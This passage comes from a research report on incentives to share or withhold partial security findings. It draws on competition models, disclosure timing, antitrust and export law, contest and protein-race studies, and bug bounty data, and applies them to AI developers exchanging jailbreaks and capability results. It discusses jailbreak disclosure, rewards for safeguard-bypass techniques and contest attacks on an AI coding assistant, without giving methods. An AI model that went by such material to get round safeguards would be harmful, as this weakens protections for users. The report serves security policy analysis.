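In both of these models, the receiving firm uses a finding but doesn't develop it. A firm with a partial result has another reason to share it, because the rival may be able to develop it further.

Suppose Acorn has an idea that makes its product cheaper to supply. If it tells Birch, Birch has a chance *p* of improving the idea and can pass the improvement back. They take turns until one of them gets stuck. Birch can't come up with the improvement unless it hears the first idea. Each improvement saves a fraction *r* of what the one before it saved. A fraction *c* of each firm's customers would buy from either firm, and on these a firm makes money only if its costs are below its rival's. The firms can keep sharing honestly as long as

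*p* × *r* ≥ *c*.

For example, suppose each firm has a million customers who will pay up to $1 each, and serving each customer initially costs $1. Acorn's first idea saves 20 cents per customer, the next would save 16, and each firm has a 50% chance of finding the next improvement. If Acorn says nothing, it makes $200,000. If it tells Birch and both keep sharing, Acorn makes an average of $233,000 when 30% of customers would buy from either firm, but only $167,000 when 50% would. Sharing and staying silent earn Acorn the same amount at 40%, which is 0.5 × 0.8.

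If Birch could find the improvement without Acorn's help, Acorn would have no reason to share its idea, because nothing it got in return would depend on its honesty. A developer's incentive to share a partial jailbreak therefore depends largely on whether a rival needs the first half to find the second. If the rival does need it, the arrangement needs little enforcement, because a developer that withholds its idea can't receive the improvement, even if nobody ever learns that it had the idea.

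Closer competition makes sharing harder here, whereas in Gal-Or and Ghose's model it makes firms share more. The difference comes from how the rival uses the finding. If the finding reassures the rival's customers, the rival can charge more, but if it lowers the rival's costs, the rival can undercut the firm that shared it. A jailbreak that helps a rival strengthen its safeguards could reassure customers in this way. A capability result that shows a rival how to train a better model is closer to a finding that lowers costs.

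The same logic limits how many firms an idea reaches. Suppose Birch shares 30% of its customers with Acorn and another 30% with a third firm, Cedar. If Acorn and Birch got stuck after the first idea, Birch expects $173,000 from passing it to Cedar and $140,000 from keeping it. If they found one improvement before getting stuck, Birch expects $219,000 from telling Cedar and $252,000 from not telling it. Birch then does better by not telling Cedar, because it would be giving away two steps, the idea and its improvement, in the hope of getting one back. Early ideas should therefore spread to more firms than well-developed ones.

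In the races for a single reward, people withheld the early results. The two predictions are compatible because only one competitor in a race collects each reward, while two firms can both use a finished idea. An AI developer could be in either position, since two developers can both block the same jailbreak but only one can be first to launch a product with a new capability.

### Sharing at once, later or never

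These models explain how much firms share, but none of them has a calendar. A rough calculation shows where delay could come from.

Suppose an AI developer finds a jailbreak that works on its own model and its competitors' models. Until it has fixed its own model, telling the competitors adds 1 percentage point a week to the chance that the jailbreak becomes public. That would cost the developer $10 million, so the expected cost of telling them is $100,000 a week. Telling them also protects their users by lowering the chance of a disaster involving a competitor's model by 0.01 percentage points a week. Such a disaster would cost the developer $500 million through new restrictions and lost customers, so the expected benefit to the developer is $50,000 a week.

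On these invented figures, the developer waits until it has fixed its own model. After that, a leak no longer hurts it, but sharing still protects the others. If they would otherwise take ten more weeks to find the jailbreak, sharing is worth $500,000, so the developer shares only if the legal review and whatever it gives away to competitors cost less than that. It would share at once if the total benefit covered the one-off costs and the weekly benefit exceeded the weekly risk of a leak, which could happen if the possible disaster were larger or the channel were very secure.

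A capability finding can follow the same pattern, with the model's release taking the place of the fix. Before the release, competitors could learn from the finding what the developer is about to release. Afterwards they can test the model themselves, so sharing the finding reveals less to them, but the warning is also less useful by then.

### How a developer differs from a bug hunter

The table compares a hunter reporting to a company with an AI developer telling its rivals. The last column gives the effect on the developer.

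| | Bug hunter | AI developer | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the report? | The company, usually only the first finder | Nobody, though rivals may share findings in return | Silence, unless rivals reciprocate |
| Does it expose the sharer's own product? | No | Yes, if the flaw is in its own model | Silence until the fix |
| Who can fix it? | The company | Each developer, in its own model | Silence if only its own model matters, sharing if rivals' models do too |
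| Does it work on rivals' models? | Matters little to the hunter | It may | Sharing if a rival's failure would hurt the developer, silence if it would help |
| Does it reveal unreleased work? | No | A capability result can | Silence until release |
| What is lost by reporting second? | The reward | Usually little | Delay |
| How often do the parties deal with each other? | Sometimes only once | Repeatedly | Sharing |
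| Who suffers from a serious failure? | The company and its users | Possibly every developer | Sharing |
| Which laws apply? | Mainly bounty terms and computer-misuse law | Antitrust, export control and liability | Mostly silence |

The row about fixes is different when a developer finds a flaw in a competitor's model. Only the competitor can fix the flaw, and the finder's own product may not be affected, so the finder's report resembles an ordinary bug report. But the finder might prefer to let its competitor be embarrassed. Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave this motive out of their model, noting that profiting from a rival's breach would by itself give a firm a reason not to share.

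Whether a competitor's failure helps or hurts a developer probably depends on how bad the failure is. If a chatbot swears at a customer, the customer may go to another developer. If a model helps someone carry out a biological attack, governments may restrict every developer and the public may stop trusting all of them. The incentive to share should therefore be strongest for the most dangerous findings, which would also do the most damage if they leaked.

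Sharing a capability result reveals more to competitors than sharing a jailbreak does. If a developer reports that an unreleased model can plan most of a cyberattack, competitors learn that the model exists, roughly how good it is and perhaps that a launch is near. The developer could reveal less by sharing the test without its own score. Competitors could then run the test on their own models, but they would have less reason to treat it as urgent.

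Reciprocity is easier when there are few developers. The Frontier Model Forum has six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Suppose Acorn and Birch decide each year whether to keep sharing, and if either stops, neither ever shares again. If Acorn stops, it saves $1.67 million that year but spends $3.33 million more in every later year than it would have if sharing had continued. Acorn does better to keep sharing if, each year, the arrangement has at least a one-in-three chance of lasting another year.

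That condition is easy to meet, but Acorn and Birch can each see whether the other is sharing. When an AI developer reports nothing for a year, the others can't easily tell whether it withheld findings or had none. A group of six would also have to agree to exclude any member that never contributed, or that member could keep receiving everyone else's reports.

Competing developers do share information in some circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun using the Forum to help detect adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one without permission. This copying harms all three companies, and evidence about who is doing it probably reveals little about their own research. They have less shared interest in reporting early signs of a dangerous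 capability, and those reports would reveal more about their research.

### Antitrust, export controls and liability

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee on June 4, 2026. He said in his written testimony that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about which security information companies may share under existing antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026). In requesting this guidance, he gave no example of a finding that a member withheld for legal reasons. He also asked for clarity about when the public could access sensitive information that companies voluntarily give the government, and he recommended building on existing channels rather than creating new ones.

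Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some exchanges of information, because these can help companies raise prices or limit output. Just Security says the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security. It adds that employees of some leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason for the lack of collaboration. Such accounts are hard to check, and a company that doesn't want to share could easily use antitrust law as an excuse.

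The same difficulty affects a case that the International Center for Law & Economics discusses. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation of only publicly released models, and antitrust concerns may prevent similar work on unreleased ones. But neither company would be eager to show a competitor an unreleased model, even if the law clearly allowed it.

US agencies now give less guidance on collaboration between competitors. The American Action Forum, a think tank, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew documents describing "safety zones", kinds of conduct they were unlikely to challenge, and told companies to consult the statutes and case law instead. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) responded by asking for explicit safe harbors for work on AI safety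 and cybersecurity.

Existing law arguably allows much of this already. Lawfare points to an antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, though it offers the exemption as a model for new legislation. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, says that coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition, but it also wants clearer guidance. The Forum's members have already signed an agreement to share vulnerabilities, which suggests that their lawyers consider at least some exchanges lawful. None of this is a legal opinion that developers may exchange any jailbreak or capability result.

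The risk probably depends a good deal on the finding. The American Action Forum describes a recent case in which the government alleged that Agri Stats's exchange of meat-industry data had enabled producers to raise prices and cut output. Sharing a prompt that gets past a safeguard is very different from that. Sharing a capability result that gives a clue to a launch date is closer, and agreeing to delay launches because of the result would be closer still. Gal-Or and Ghose's model gives the concern some support. In the example above, sharing is profitable because it leads the firms to charge $72.50 instead of $67, even though they never discuss prices. Customers also get more secure products, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that society gains overall as long as the firms don't use their meetings to fix prices.

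US export controls could also complicate sharing, because they restrict the transfer of certain technology to other countries and can cover disclosure to foreign nationals inside the United States. A general description of a jailbreak seems unlikely to be a problem, but evidence of a dangerous capability may have to include the model's answers about a pathogen or a cyberweapon. A developer could send the warning without the answers, but recipients would then find it harder to check.

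Liability could discourage or encourage sharing. A report to competitors records what the developer knew and when, and someone harmed by the model could later use that record in court. This gives the developer a reason to stay silent, or at least to wait until the fix is ready. But a court might treat a failure to warn as negligent, and a competitor that receives a warning has a stronger reason to act on it. Gal-Or and Ghose note that when ISACs were new, firms worried about liability for information shared in good faith and about the release of their reports under freedom of information law.

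Some of those early fears about leaks were justified. Gal-Or and Ghose report that someone obtained documents from CERT, a government-sponsored center that collected reports of software flaws, and posted details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list. In January 2003 the security company NGSS accused CERT of passing its findings to third parties, including potential competitors, and stopped working with it.

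## Experiments and field studies on sharing unfinished work in contests and science

The race models depend on facts that were mostly assumed, such as how much a competitor gains from seeing a rival's unfinished work or loses by coming second. A programming contest, an archive of protein structures and several surveys of scientists supply some of those facts. None involved security flaws or AI models.

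### A contest with the code on show

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to write software. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that labels a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The contest attracted 733 people from 69 countries, 44% of them professionals and the rest students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill and randomly divided them into three groups of similar ability.

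Entrants in the secret group could see each other's scores but not each other's code. In the open group, everyone could read the code of every submission as soon as it arrived. The mixed group worked under the secret group's rules for a week and then under the open group's rules for a week.

The secret and open groups each had $2,000 in prizes, half of it paid at the end of each week. In the secret group, each week's $1,000 went to the five best programs, with $500 for the winner and $50 for fifth place. In the open group, half the money went to the five best programs and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

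| | Secret | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People in the group** | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| **People who submitted anything** | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| **Submissions** | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| **Different approaches tried** | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| **Best score** | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| **Median score** | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Those who took part in the open group put in less effort than those in the secret group, making three submissions each against seven and reporting 10 hours of work against 14. (The paper's table gives 3.9 submissions each for the open group, but 99 submissions from 33 people is three, which also matches the 56% drop in the text.) Fewer people took part in the open group, 33 against 46, but this difference is less certain. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, although Boudreau and Lakhani say the difference becomes clearer after adjusting for skill.

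The open group still produced the best program. Of its 33 participants, 30 read other people's code, opening an average of 34 submissions each, and most of their scores rose together towards the best score so far. The open group also tried fewer approaches than the secret group, 19 compared with 27, and concentrated on the promising ones. An AI developer that wants testers to find many kinds of jailbreak might therefore prefer secrecy. But some of the difference probably comes from the open group's lower effort, since it tried more approaches per submission.

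TopCoder's members are a fairly good match for bug hunters, because they compete online for modest prizes and many are students or have other jobs. But the contest measured effort, quality and variety, not willingness to share, which the rules decided for everyone. People in the open group could hide code only by not submitting it, which left it unscored. Some may have done this. The open group made about one submission for every three hours of work, compared with one every two hours in the secret group, and Boudreau and Lakhani mention that people might have delayed submissions to limit what rivals saw. Reading other people's code may also have saved them from testing ideas themselves, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

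The contest ran only once under each rule, so a few unusual entrants could have affected the results. It is somewhat reassuring that the mixed group came between the other two on most measures. A bigger problem is that the open group also had smaller prizes for the best programs, so its drop in effort may have been due to the prizes rather than the sharing. An AI developer that split a fixed budget between rewards for partial and complete jailbreaks would also be cutting its top prize.

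Most of the race models assume that everyone works steadily to the end, but the contest suggests otherwise. Bergstrom and colleagues' model allowed people to drop out, and in their example sharing slightly delayed the final answer. In the contest, participation fell but the final answer improved, because people could build on each other's code. A private bug bounty would not have this benefit.

*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which 120 people played a treasure-hunting game in groups of four, half of them under a rule that protected a first discovery and half without it. Another 34 people played alone. Protecting the first discovery is closer to a first-finder reward than TopCoder's ranked prizes are. But here too the experimenters set the rule, so the game can't show whether players would choose to tell rivals about a partial find.

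### What it costs to come second

Many models of science assume that the second team to publish gets nothing, like a bug bounty hunter who reports a duplicate. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this assumption with records from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures of proteins and other large molecules. Working out a protein's structure can take months or years, and there is usually one right answer. Biologists upload a finished structure around the time they submit a paper on it, and the archive keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later.

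Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams uploaded structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see a rival's. Because the losing team had already finished its work, comparing winners with losers mostly captures the effect of coming second. The winners could still have been better scientists on average, but Hill and Stein found that the results were hard to predict from the teams' records.

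Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. The second paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Coming second seemed to hurt beginners more in the long run, as their later work received 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% fewer for experienced scientists. The winner took 65% of the citations when a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, but only 46% when the obscure laboratory won.

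Paying for duplicates may be fairer to hunters, but it reduces the penalty for coming second and so makes withholding a partial result more attractive. If a duplicate paid 79% as much as a first report, Ada would report her small flaw at once only if her chance of being overtaken were above 93%, up from 73% in the original example.

However, scientists think losing is much worse than it is. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a losing paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner. They put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, whereas the archive's records suggest 3%. With a 59% penalty, Ada's threshold would be 82%. If bug hunters overestimate the risk of a duplicate as much as biologists overestimate the risk of being scooped, they will report partial findings sooner than a model using the true odds would predict.

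Bug hunters probably lose more by coming second than the biologists do. A salaried scientist who comes second still has a paper, while a freelance hunter who submits a duplicate may earn nothing for it.

### Racing makes people faster and less careful

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the same archive to study how competition affects the work itself. They predicted how many citations each protein's structure would earn, using only facts scientists knew before they started, such as the species the protein came from. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

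Promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams uploaded the structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner after collecting their data. The structures also scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of technical quality, which includes how fine a detail the data can show.

To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia, whose job was to release a wide range of structures and who published papers on only 19% of them. The quality of the consortia's structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but by less than it did for other researchers, and the consortia spent slightly longer on the promising ones. Hill and Stein conclude from the difference that competition cut the time spent by more than four months and quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

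They also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing said they would submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields gave similar answers, although what people say about an imaginary project may differ from what they do in a real one.

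All of this only indirectly supports the prediction that first-finder rewards speed up complete reports. Hill and Stein measured how long people took to finish a project, not how long they waited to share a finished result. They also compared projects with more and less competition, while the reward for being first stayed much the same.

A rough protein structure may be enough to show what the protein does but not to design a drug. About 35% of the structures from outside the consortia missed one proposed standard for drug design. A hurried jailbreak report could also serve as a warning but contain too little detail for staff to reproduce the problem. A bug report with so little detail would not earn the reward under Chrome's rules.

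The consortia also uploaded their structures much sooner, about seven months after collecting the data on average, compared with about 20 months for everyone else. Their proteins were simpler, which may explain part of the gap, but they also didn't wait until they had a paper to submit. Although competition made scientists hurry with their most contested projects, the people with the least interest in winning released their results soonest. An AI developer's safety team might therefore share findings faster if its managers judged it on how quickly it warned others rather than on publications.

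### Who talks before publishing

Surveys come closer to measuring willingness to share. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018) asked more than 7,100 academics in nine fields whether they disclosed results before publishing or publicly presenting them. About 67% did, according to Georgia Tech's *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*. The most common reason was to get comments from colleagues. Others wanted to claim credit, find collaborators or discourage people from working on the same problem.

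However, most of what they shared was nearly finished. Fewer than 7% disclosed their work at the earliest stage, while about 40% typically disclosed it once they were sure of a result but before they submitted the paper. The 67% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often they share partial results.

Mathematicians were the most likely to disclose results before publication, at 78%. Marie Thursby suggests that in fields like mathematics, results are easier to build on separately and it is easier to tell who did what. Her explanation fits Heesen's argument about credit for intermediate steps, but it is less encouraging for jailbreaks, where duplicates are harder to identify. Engineers (56%) and computer scientists (43%) were less likely to disclose, and Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* notes that commercial interest could help explain this.

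In the models of step-by-step races, more competitors make people readier to share, but the surveys found the opposite. Haeussler and colleagues found that scientists share less when competition is stronger, both with individual colleagues and with the wider community. *For Money or Glory?* found that secrecy was most closely related to the fear of being scooped. Only 13% of experimental biologists in 1998 felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. Researchers in crowded biomedical fields gave similar accounts in interviews for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, while some in less crowded fields found openness easier and said it brought them collaborators.

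One explanation is that telling colleagues about a half-finished result doesn't secure credit for it, unlike sharing in the models. More competitors then means only more people who could use the idea. Another is that competition is strongest where the final result is most valuable, as Hill and Stein found, and that value gives researchers a reason to withhold the early steps. The surveys don't show which explanation matters more.

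In a private bug bounty, the company records who reported first and rivals don't see the report, so having more hunters should still encourage early reporting. AI developers that share findings with each other are more like the scientists, unless they keep a similar record of who was first. Even so, the comparison between scientists and companies is loose, because the surveys all covered academics, who need to publish eventually.

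Commercial pressure doesn't always lead to secrecy, either. In *For Money or Glory?*, scientists with industry funding were more secretive, but those who collaborated with industry were less secretive. Patenting was associated with greater secrecy among mathematicians and physicists but not among experimental biologists. A scientist interviewed for *“Open science” meets commercial realities*, a study of synthetic biology in Australia, described a conflict that AI researchers might recognize. The university's commercialization office wanted the research group to "say nothing" until a certain point in patenting, while the scientist needed to present and publish the work.

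### When sharing is a condition of the reward

For many years, the Protein Data Bank had trouble getting scientists to contribute. Hill and Stein report that its staff tried direct requests, public cajoling and even prize draws. From the early 1990s, most journals required authors to deposit a structure before publishing a paper on it, and Hill and Stein believe the archive now contains nearly every solved structure. But the journals required the data only at publication, so partial results stayed private. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated their findings before a journal published them.

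Scientists in the Human Genome Project shared their work much earlier. Boudreau and Lakhani describe how more than a thousand scientists from over 30 laboratories agreed to release their sequence data publicly within 24 hours of discovery. They agreed even though a private company, Celera, was racing them and could use the data. Their funders had made the agreement a condition of stable funding, so a laboratory didn't need to win a race to be paid. Competing AI developers have no common funder that could impose such a condition. Publicly releasing a partial jailbreak within a day would also help people who wanted to misuse it.

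## What bug bounty data and surveys show about prompt, delayed and withheld reports

Bounty records and hunters' own accounts match the situation of outsiders reporting to an AI developer more closely than academic research does. They are good evidence of how much work a reward attracts, but they provide mostly indirect evidence of how long people hold back what they find.

### Google's reward increase of July 2024

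Google had barely changed the rewards in its main bug bounty since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 but did not change rewards for its least sensitive ones. Wang and colleagues compared bugs reported in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months after it. Their data covered 957 bugs from 487 people in the main bounty, including its Google Cloud branch, and 367 bugs from 199 people in two smaller Google bounties whose published rewards stayed about the same.

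They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of bugs divided by the percentage rise in the average payment. An elasticity of 0.2 means doubling payments brings in 20% more bugs.

| | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All bugs in the main bounty** | 36.6 | 49.6 | 171% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
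| **Bugs in the most sensitive products** | 0.3 | 3.3 | 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| **Exceptional reports** | 1.5 | 5.7 | 128% | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| **Smaller bounties, for comparison** | 14.9 | 16.5 | 76% | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

(The monthly averages and payment rise in the top row follow from the study's other figures.)

The extra money brought in relatively few additional bugs overall but many more of the kind Google most wanted. However, the elasticity of 7.24 is based on only six bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. For bugs that Google's reviewers rated as high or critical severity, the elasticity was only 0.26.

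Hunters who had taken part before the reward increase found fewer bugs in total afterwards, which is normal because some people always leave. But they found more bugs in the most sensitive products and wrote more exceptional reports, so the increase seems to have redirected their work. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but they now included a small group who each found many bugs in their first six months. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs incidentally and respond little to higher pay, while a few professionals respond a great deal.

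The comparison with the smaller bounties is imperfect because their average payment also rose by 76%, even though the published rewards had not changed. Google also launched a separate Cloud bounty in October 2024, which may itself have attracted attention. When Wang and colleagues excluded Cloud bugs, about 48% of the total, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value bugs remained.

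Report dates can't measure delay directly, but the timing of the increase gives a hint. If hunters had been holding back bugs that were ready to report until Google paid more, reports should have jumped in July and then dropped once those bugs were in. Reports should have climbed gradually if the money sent people to look for new bugs, which take weeks or months to find.

The number of exceptional reports rose gradually, with no clear jump. Reports of bugs in the most sensitive products jumped by about two a month and then kept rising. Some hunters may have already found, or partly worked out, such bugs when the rewards rose, though anyone who didn't expect the increase had no reason to wait for it. Twenty bugs over six months are too few to distinguish a small stockpile from quick work.

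### Dating a discovery

Often only the hunter's own notes record when a flaw was discovered. For some flaws, the reporting delay still has a known upper limit, because nobody can find a flaw before a programmer introduces it. Mozilla encourages hunters to test Nightly, a version of its Firefox browser that is updated daily. If a flaw enters Nightly on Monday and someone reports it on Thursday, the finder held it for three days at most.

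This limit doesn't help with old code. Privacy Guides' *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows Full System Takeover* (2026) describes a flaw that entered the Linux operating system in 2011 and stayed there until April 2026. The dates alone are consistent with a delay of any length up to 15 years, though nothing suggests that the finders delayed reporting it.

Hunters who search with AI agents may have logs showing when they found each bug. If enough hunters shared these logs, comparing them with report dates would measure delay properly, but it would still miss flaws that are never reported to the company. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy flaws and may resell them to people who will use them, tend to offer far more than bounties do, though for a much narrower range of flaws.

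Another approach uses rediscovery, when a second person independently finds the same flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox bounties, uses the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard a flaw is to find. A hunter who waits risks someone else rediscovering the flaw and reporting it first. In the original example, Ada reported her small flaw at once only if her chance of being overtaken within six weeks was above 73%. That would require other people to find and report the flaw about once every four and a half weeks, which seems unlikely for anything but an easy bug.

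Bug hunters have the least reason to withhold flaws that others would soon find. If attackers search in the same places, delay also does the most harm for these flaws, so the first-finder reward encourages prompt reporting most strongly where it is most useful. A hunter who finds an obscure flaw feels little pressure from rivals, and the same would be true of a tester who finds an unusual jailbreak that few others would think of.

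A company's duplicate rate can be a poor measure of this risk because it also depends on how quickly the company fixes flaws. Suppose that other people find and report a certain flaw once every 20 weeks on average. If the company fixes it two weeks after the first report, it can expect 0.1 duplicates. If the fix takes 13 weeks, it can expect 0.65. Ada's risk over six weeks is about 26% in both cases. The duplicate rate also misses flaws that two hunters have both found but not reported.

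### What hunters say

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives*, asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them about bounties, had 159 compare the importance of the answers and interviewed 24. Duplicates bothered them, but other things bothered them more. Only four of the 56 brought up duplicates without prompting, compared with 30 who mentioned slow or missing replies. In the comparison of 16 problems, duplicates came fifth. (The paper's text says fourth, but its table puts them just behind poor support from bounty platforms.)

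One interviewee described bug hunting as a "first come, first serve" competition. Six blamed the number of duplicate reports on companies taking too long to fix flaws. Three thought duplicates were mainly a problem with easy bugs, and two said they avoided bugs they considered popular with other hunters. A first-finder reward can therefore influence what people look for as well as when they report it. An AI developer's testers might likewise skip the obvious kinds of jailbreak because they assume someone else has already reported them.

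The survey covers 54 factors, but not how long a hunter waits before reporting. It does contain some evidence of permanent withholding. Two interviewees said they might not report a potential bug, to avoid an argument over whether the bounty covered it. This reason has nothing to do with rivals or a larger prize, so a faster or more generous first-finder reward might not change their behavior, but clearer rules might. Such arguments could be more common for AI findings, because people can easily disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

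Five interviewees suspected that companies might trick hunters to avoid paying them. One described companies that fix the bug, then lower its severity rating and stop replying. Such distrust could discourage hunters from reporting a partial finding, but it could also discourage them from holding out for a bonus, so it doesn't clearly make them more likely to wait.

Three hunters who specialized in serious bugs cared more about the highest payments than the small ones. Three others looked mainly at the payments for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything more serious. Ada's temptation to withhold a minor bug in the hope of completing a chain probably applies to the specialists, who have a realistic chance of doing so. Most reports of minor flaws may come from people who would never have withheld them.

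Publishing a bug can set off a race to report it to other companies. Four interviewees said that hunters can sometimes reproduce a published bug in other companies' products, and one said that "everyone will be trying to score the same issue" elsewhere. A published jailbreak that worked on several developers' models could likewise lead outsiders to hurry to claim a reward from each developer.

Each interviewee discussed only some of the topics, so these counts show that some people hold a view but can't be used to estimate how common it is. The sample also leaves out people who tried bug hunting and gave up, and they may have had the worst experiences with duplicates.

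### Contests that encourage stockpiling

Stockpiling is easiest to see when a reward is offered only on a particular date. Google held a one-day contest called Pwnium at a security conference each year, with large prizes for chains of bugs in Chrome OS. Explaining why Google was ending it, Willis (2015) wrote in *Pwnium V* that anyone who found a good enough chain would very probably save it for the contest. Users would remain at risk in the meantime, and the finder might lose the prize to someone with the same bug.

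Google moved the prizes into its ordinary Chrome bounty, where hunters could claim up to $50,000 year-round. The contest's handful of participants had told Google they wanted this option. Willis doesn't say how many bugs people had saved, but his team ran the contest and dealt with the entrants, so his account deserves some weight. After the change, hunters no longer had to wait for a date, but they still had a reason to wait until a chain was complete. Google tried to solve that problem a year later with the Project Zero Prize and failed.

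Pwn2Own, the contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, still takes place on fixed dates. In May 2026 its Berlin event reportedly ran out of room for entrants for the first time. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026), some of those turned away published working attacks on Firefox, Nvidia products and AI platforms before fixes existed. This is unusually direct evidence of withholding, because the researchers had finished findings and were saving them for the contest. Outsiders learned of this only because the contest turned the researchers away. It is unclear how long they had held the findings.

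*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws. Other entrants lost out by waiting. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that two successful attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, used flaws the organizer already had on file.

For the next contest, in October, the Zero Day Initiative announced that it would close registration after 80 complete entries or on October 1, whichever came first. Its rules for the May contest had set only a closing date. The limit gives entrants a reason to register early, but not to tell the product's maker any earlier, since the prize still depends on demonstrating the attack at the event.

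### Recording who was first without revealing the finding

Google's kernelCTF has some of the most precise rules about who is first. It pays people who break into Linux test machines and copy a secret string, the "flag", as proof. The contest's forerunner offered $31,337 for the first valid attack using a given flaw (Google, 2022). When Google introduced the new name, the maximum for one submission was $133,337 (Google, 2023). The finders of the 15-year-old Linux flaw received $92,337.

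Under an older version of the rules, written when the main test machine ran Linux 6.1, Google paid only for the first successful submission against each version of Linux on that machine. It installed a new version every two to four weeks. A hunter who was ready just after someone else had claimed the current version had to wait for the next one, unless the attack also worked on another test machine. This limit on payments could therefore delay the submission of a finished attack by a few weeks.

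The rules were more helpful for unpatched flaws. Google did not want the details of such a flaw before a patch was available, but the hunter needed to establish a claim.

- The hunter submitted the flag and a hash of the attack file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. It showed that the hunter had the attack on that date without revealing how it worked.
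- Within seven days, the hunter reported the flaw to the people who maintain Linux.
- Once they had patched it, the hunter had seven days to send Google the details. During that week, nobody could take the reward by working out the flaw from the patch.

Competing AI developers could use a similar method to record who found a jailbreak first. But a hash alone would make withholding less risky, because a developer could secure its claim and then say nothing for a year. The requirement to report within seven days gets the information to someone who can act on it. The developers would also need to agree on who should receive the report.

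The clock starts only when the hunter submits a working attack. Someone who has found a flaw but can't yet exploit it has nothing to submit and has a financial reason not to tell the maintainers. Once the maintainers patch the flaw, the hunter loses the bonus for unpatched flaws, and other people can use the patch to build their own attacks. The bonus is $20,000, nearly as much as the basic reward of $21,337. The rules therefore encourage hunters to report working attacks promptly but leave them a reason to withhold partial findings.

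Google also used the timing of payment to influence publication. It processed a reward only after the hunter had published the attack and at least 30 days had passed since the flaw became public. Waiting to publish therefore delayed payment only if the hunter waited beyond those 30 days.

### How bounties treat incomplete work

As described earlier, Google accepts the first piece of an incomplete chain immediately and pays the bonus later. It also offers research grants, which it recommends to hunters who worry about duplicates because the grants pay even if they find nothing. A hunter with a grant therefore still gets some money if a rival reports the same bug first. However, a grant speeds up reporting only if the hunter isn't hoping for a larger reward, since they can still save a small bug for a chain.

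Under Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program*, the company sets the payment for a Firefox bug after the finder and the developers have discussed it, not on the basis of the initial report. The finder doesn't need a complete attack and can earn more by improving the evidence afterwards. The report must still contain a simple test that reproduces the bug, together with either a crash record or an explanation of the cause. If the initial report doesn't contain enough information to act on and someone else supplies what is missing, Mozilla may make an exception to its first-finder rule.

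Mozilla also pays separately for some parts of a chain. Firefox has barriers that limit the damage from other flaws, and a hunter can earn up to $3,000 for getting past one under artificial test conditions, without a complete attack. If the hunter gets past the same barrier in a real attack worth $10,000, Mozilla adds a 50% bonus, for a total of $15,000.

Suppose Ada has found a way past a barrier and has a 30% chance of finding a separate $10,000 flaw within six weeks. If she reports the bypass now and later finds the second flaw, she earns $13,000, assuming that flaw keeps its full value. If she waits and combines them, she earns $15,000. She would wait only if the chance of someone else reporting the bypass first were below 17%, compared with 73% in the original example. The threshold is lower because she can earn more by reporting the two findings separately. An AI developer could apply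 the same principle by paying for a technique that defeats one safeguard even when another safeguard still blocks the answer.

### Mozilla's retreat from "first reporter wins"

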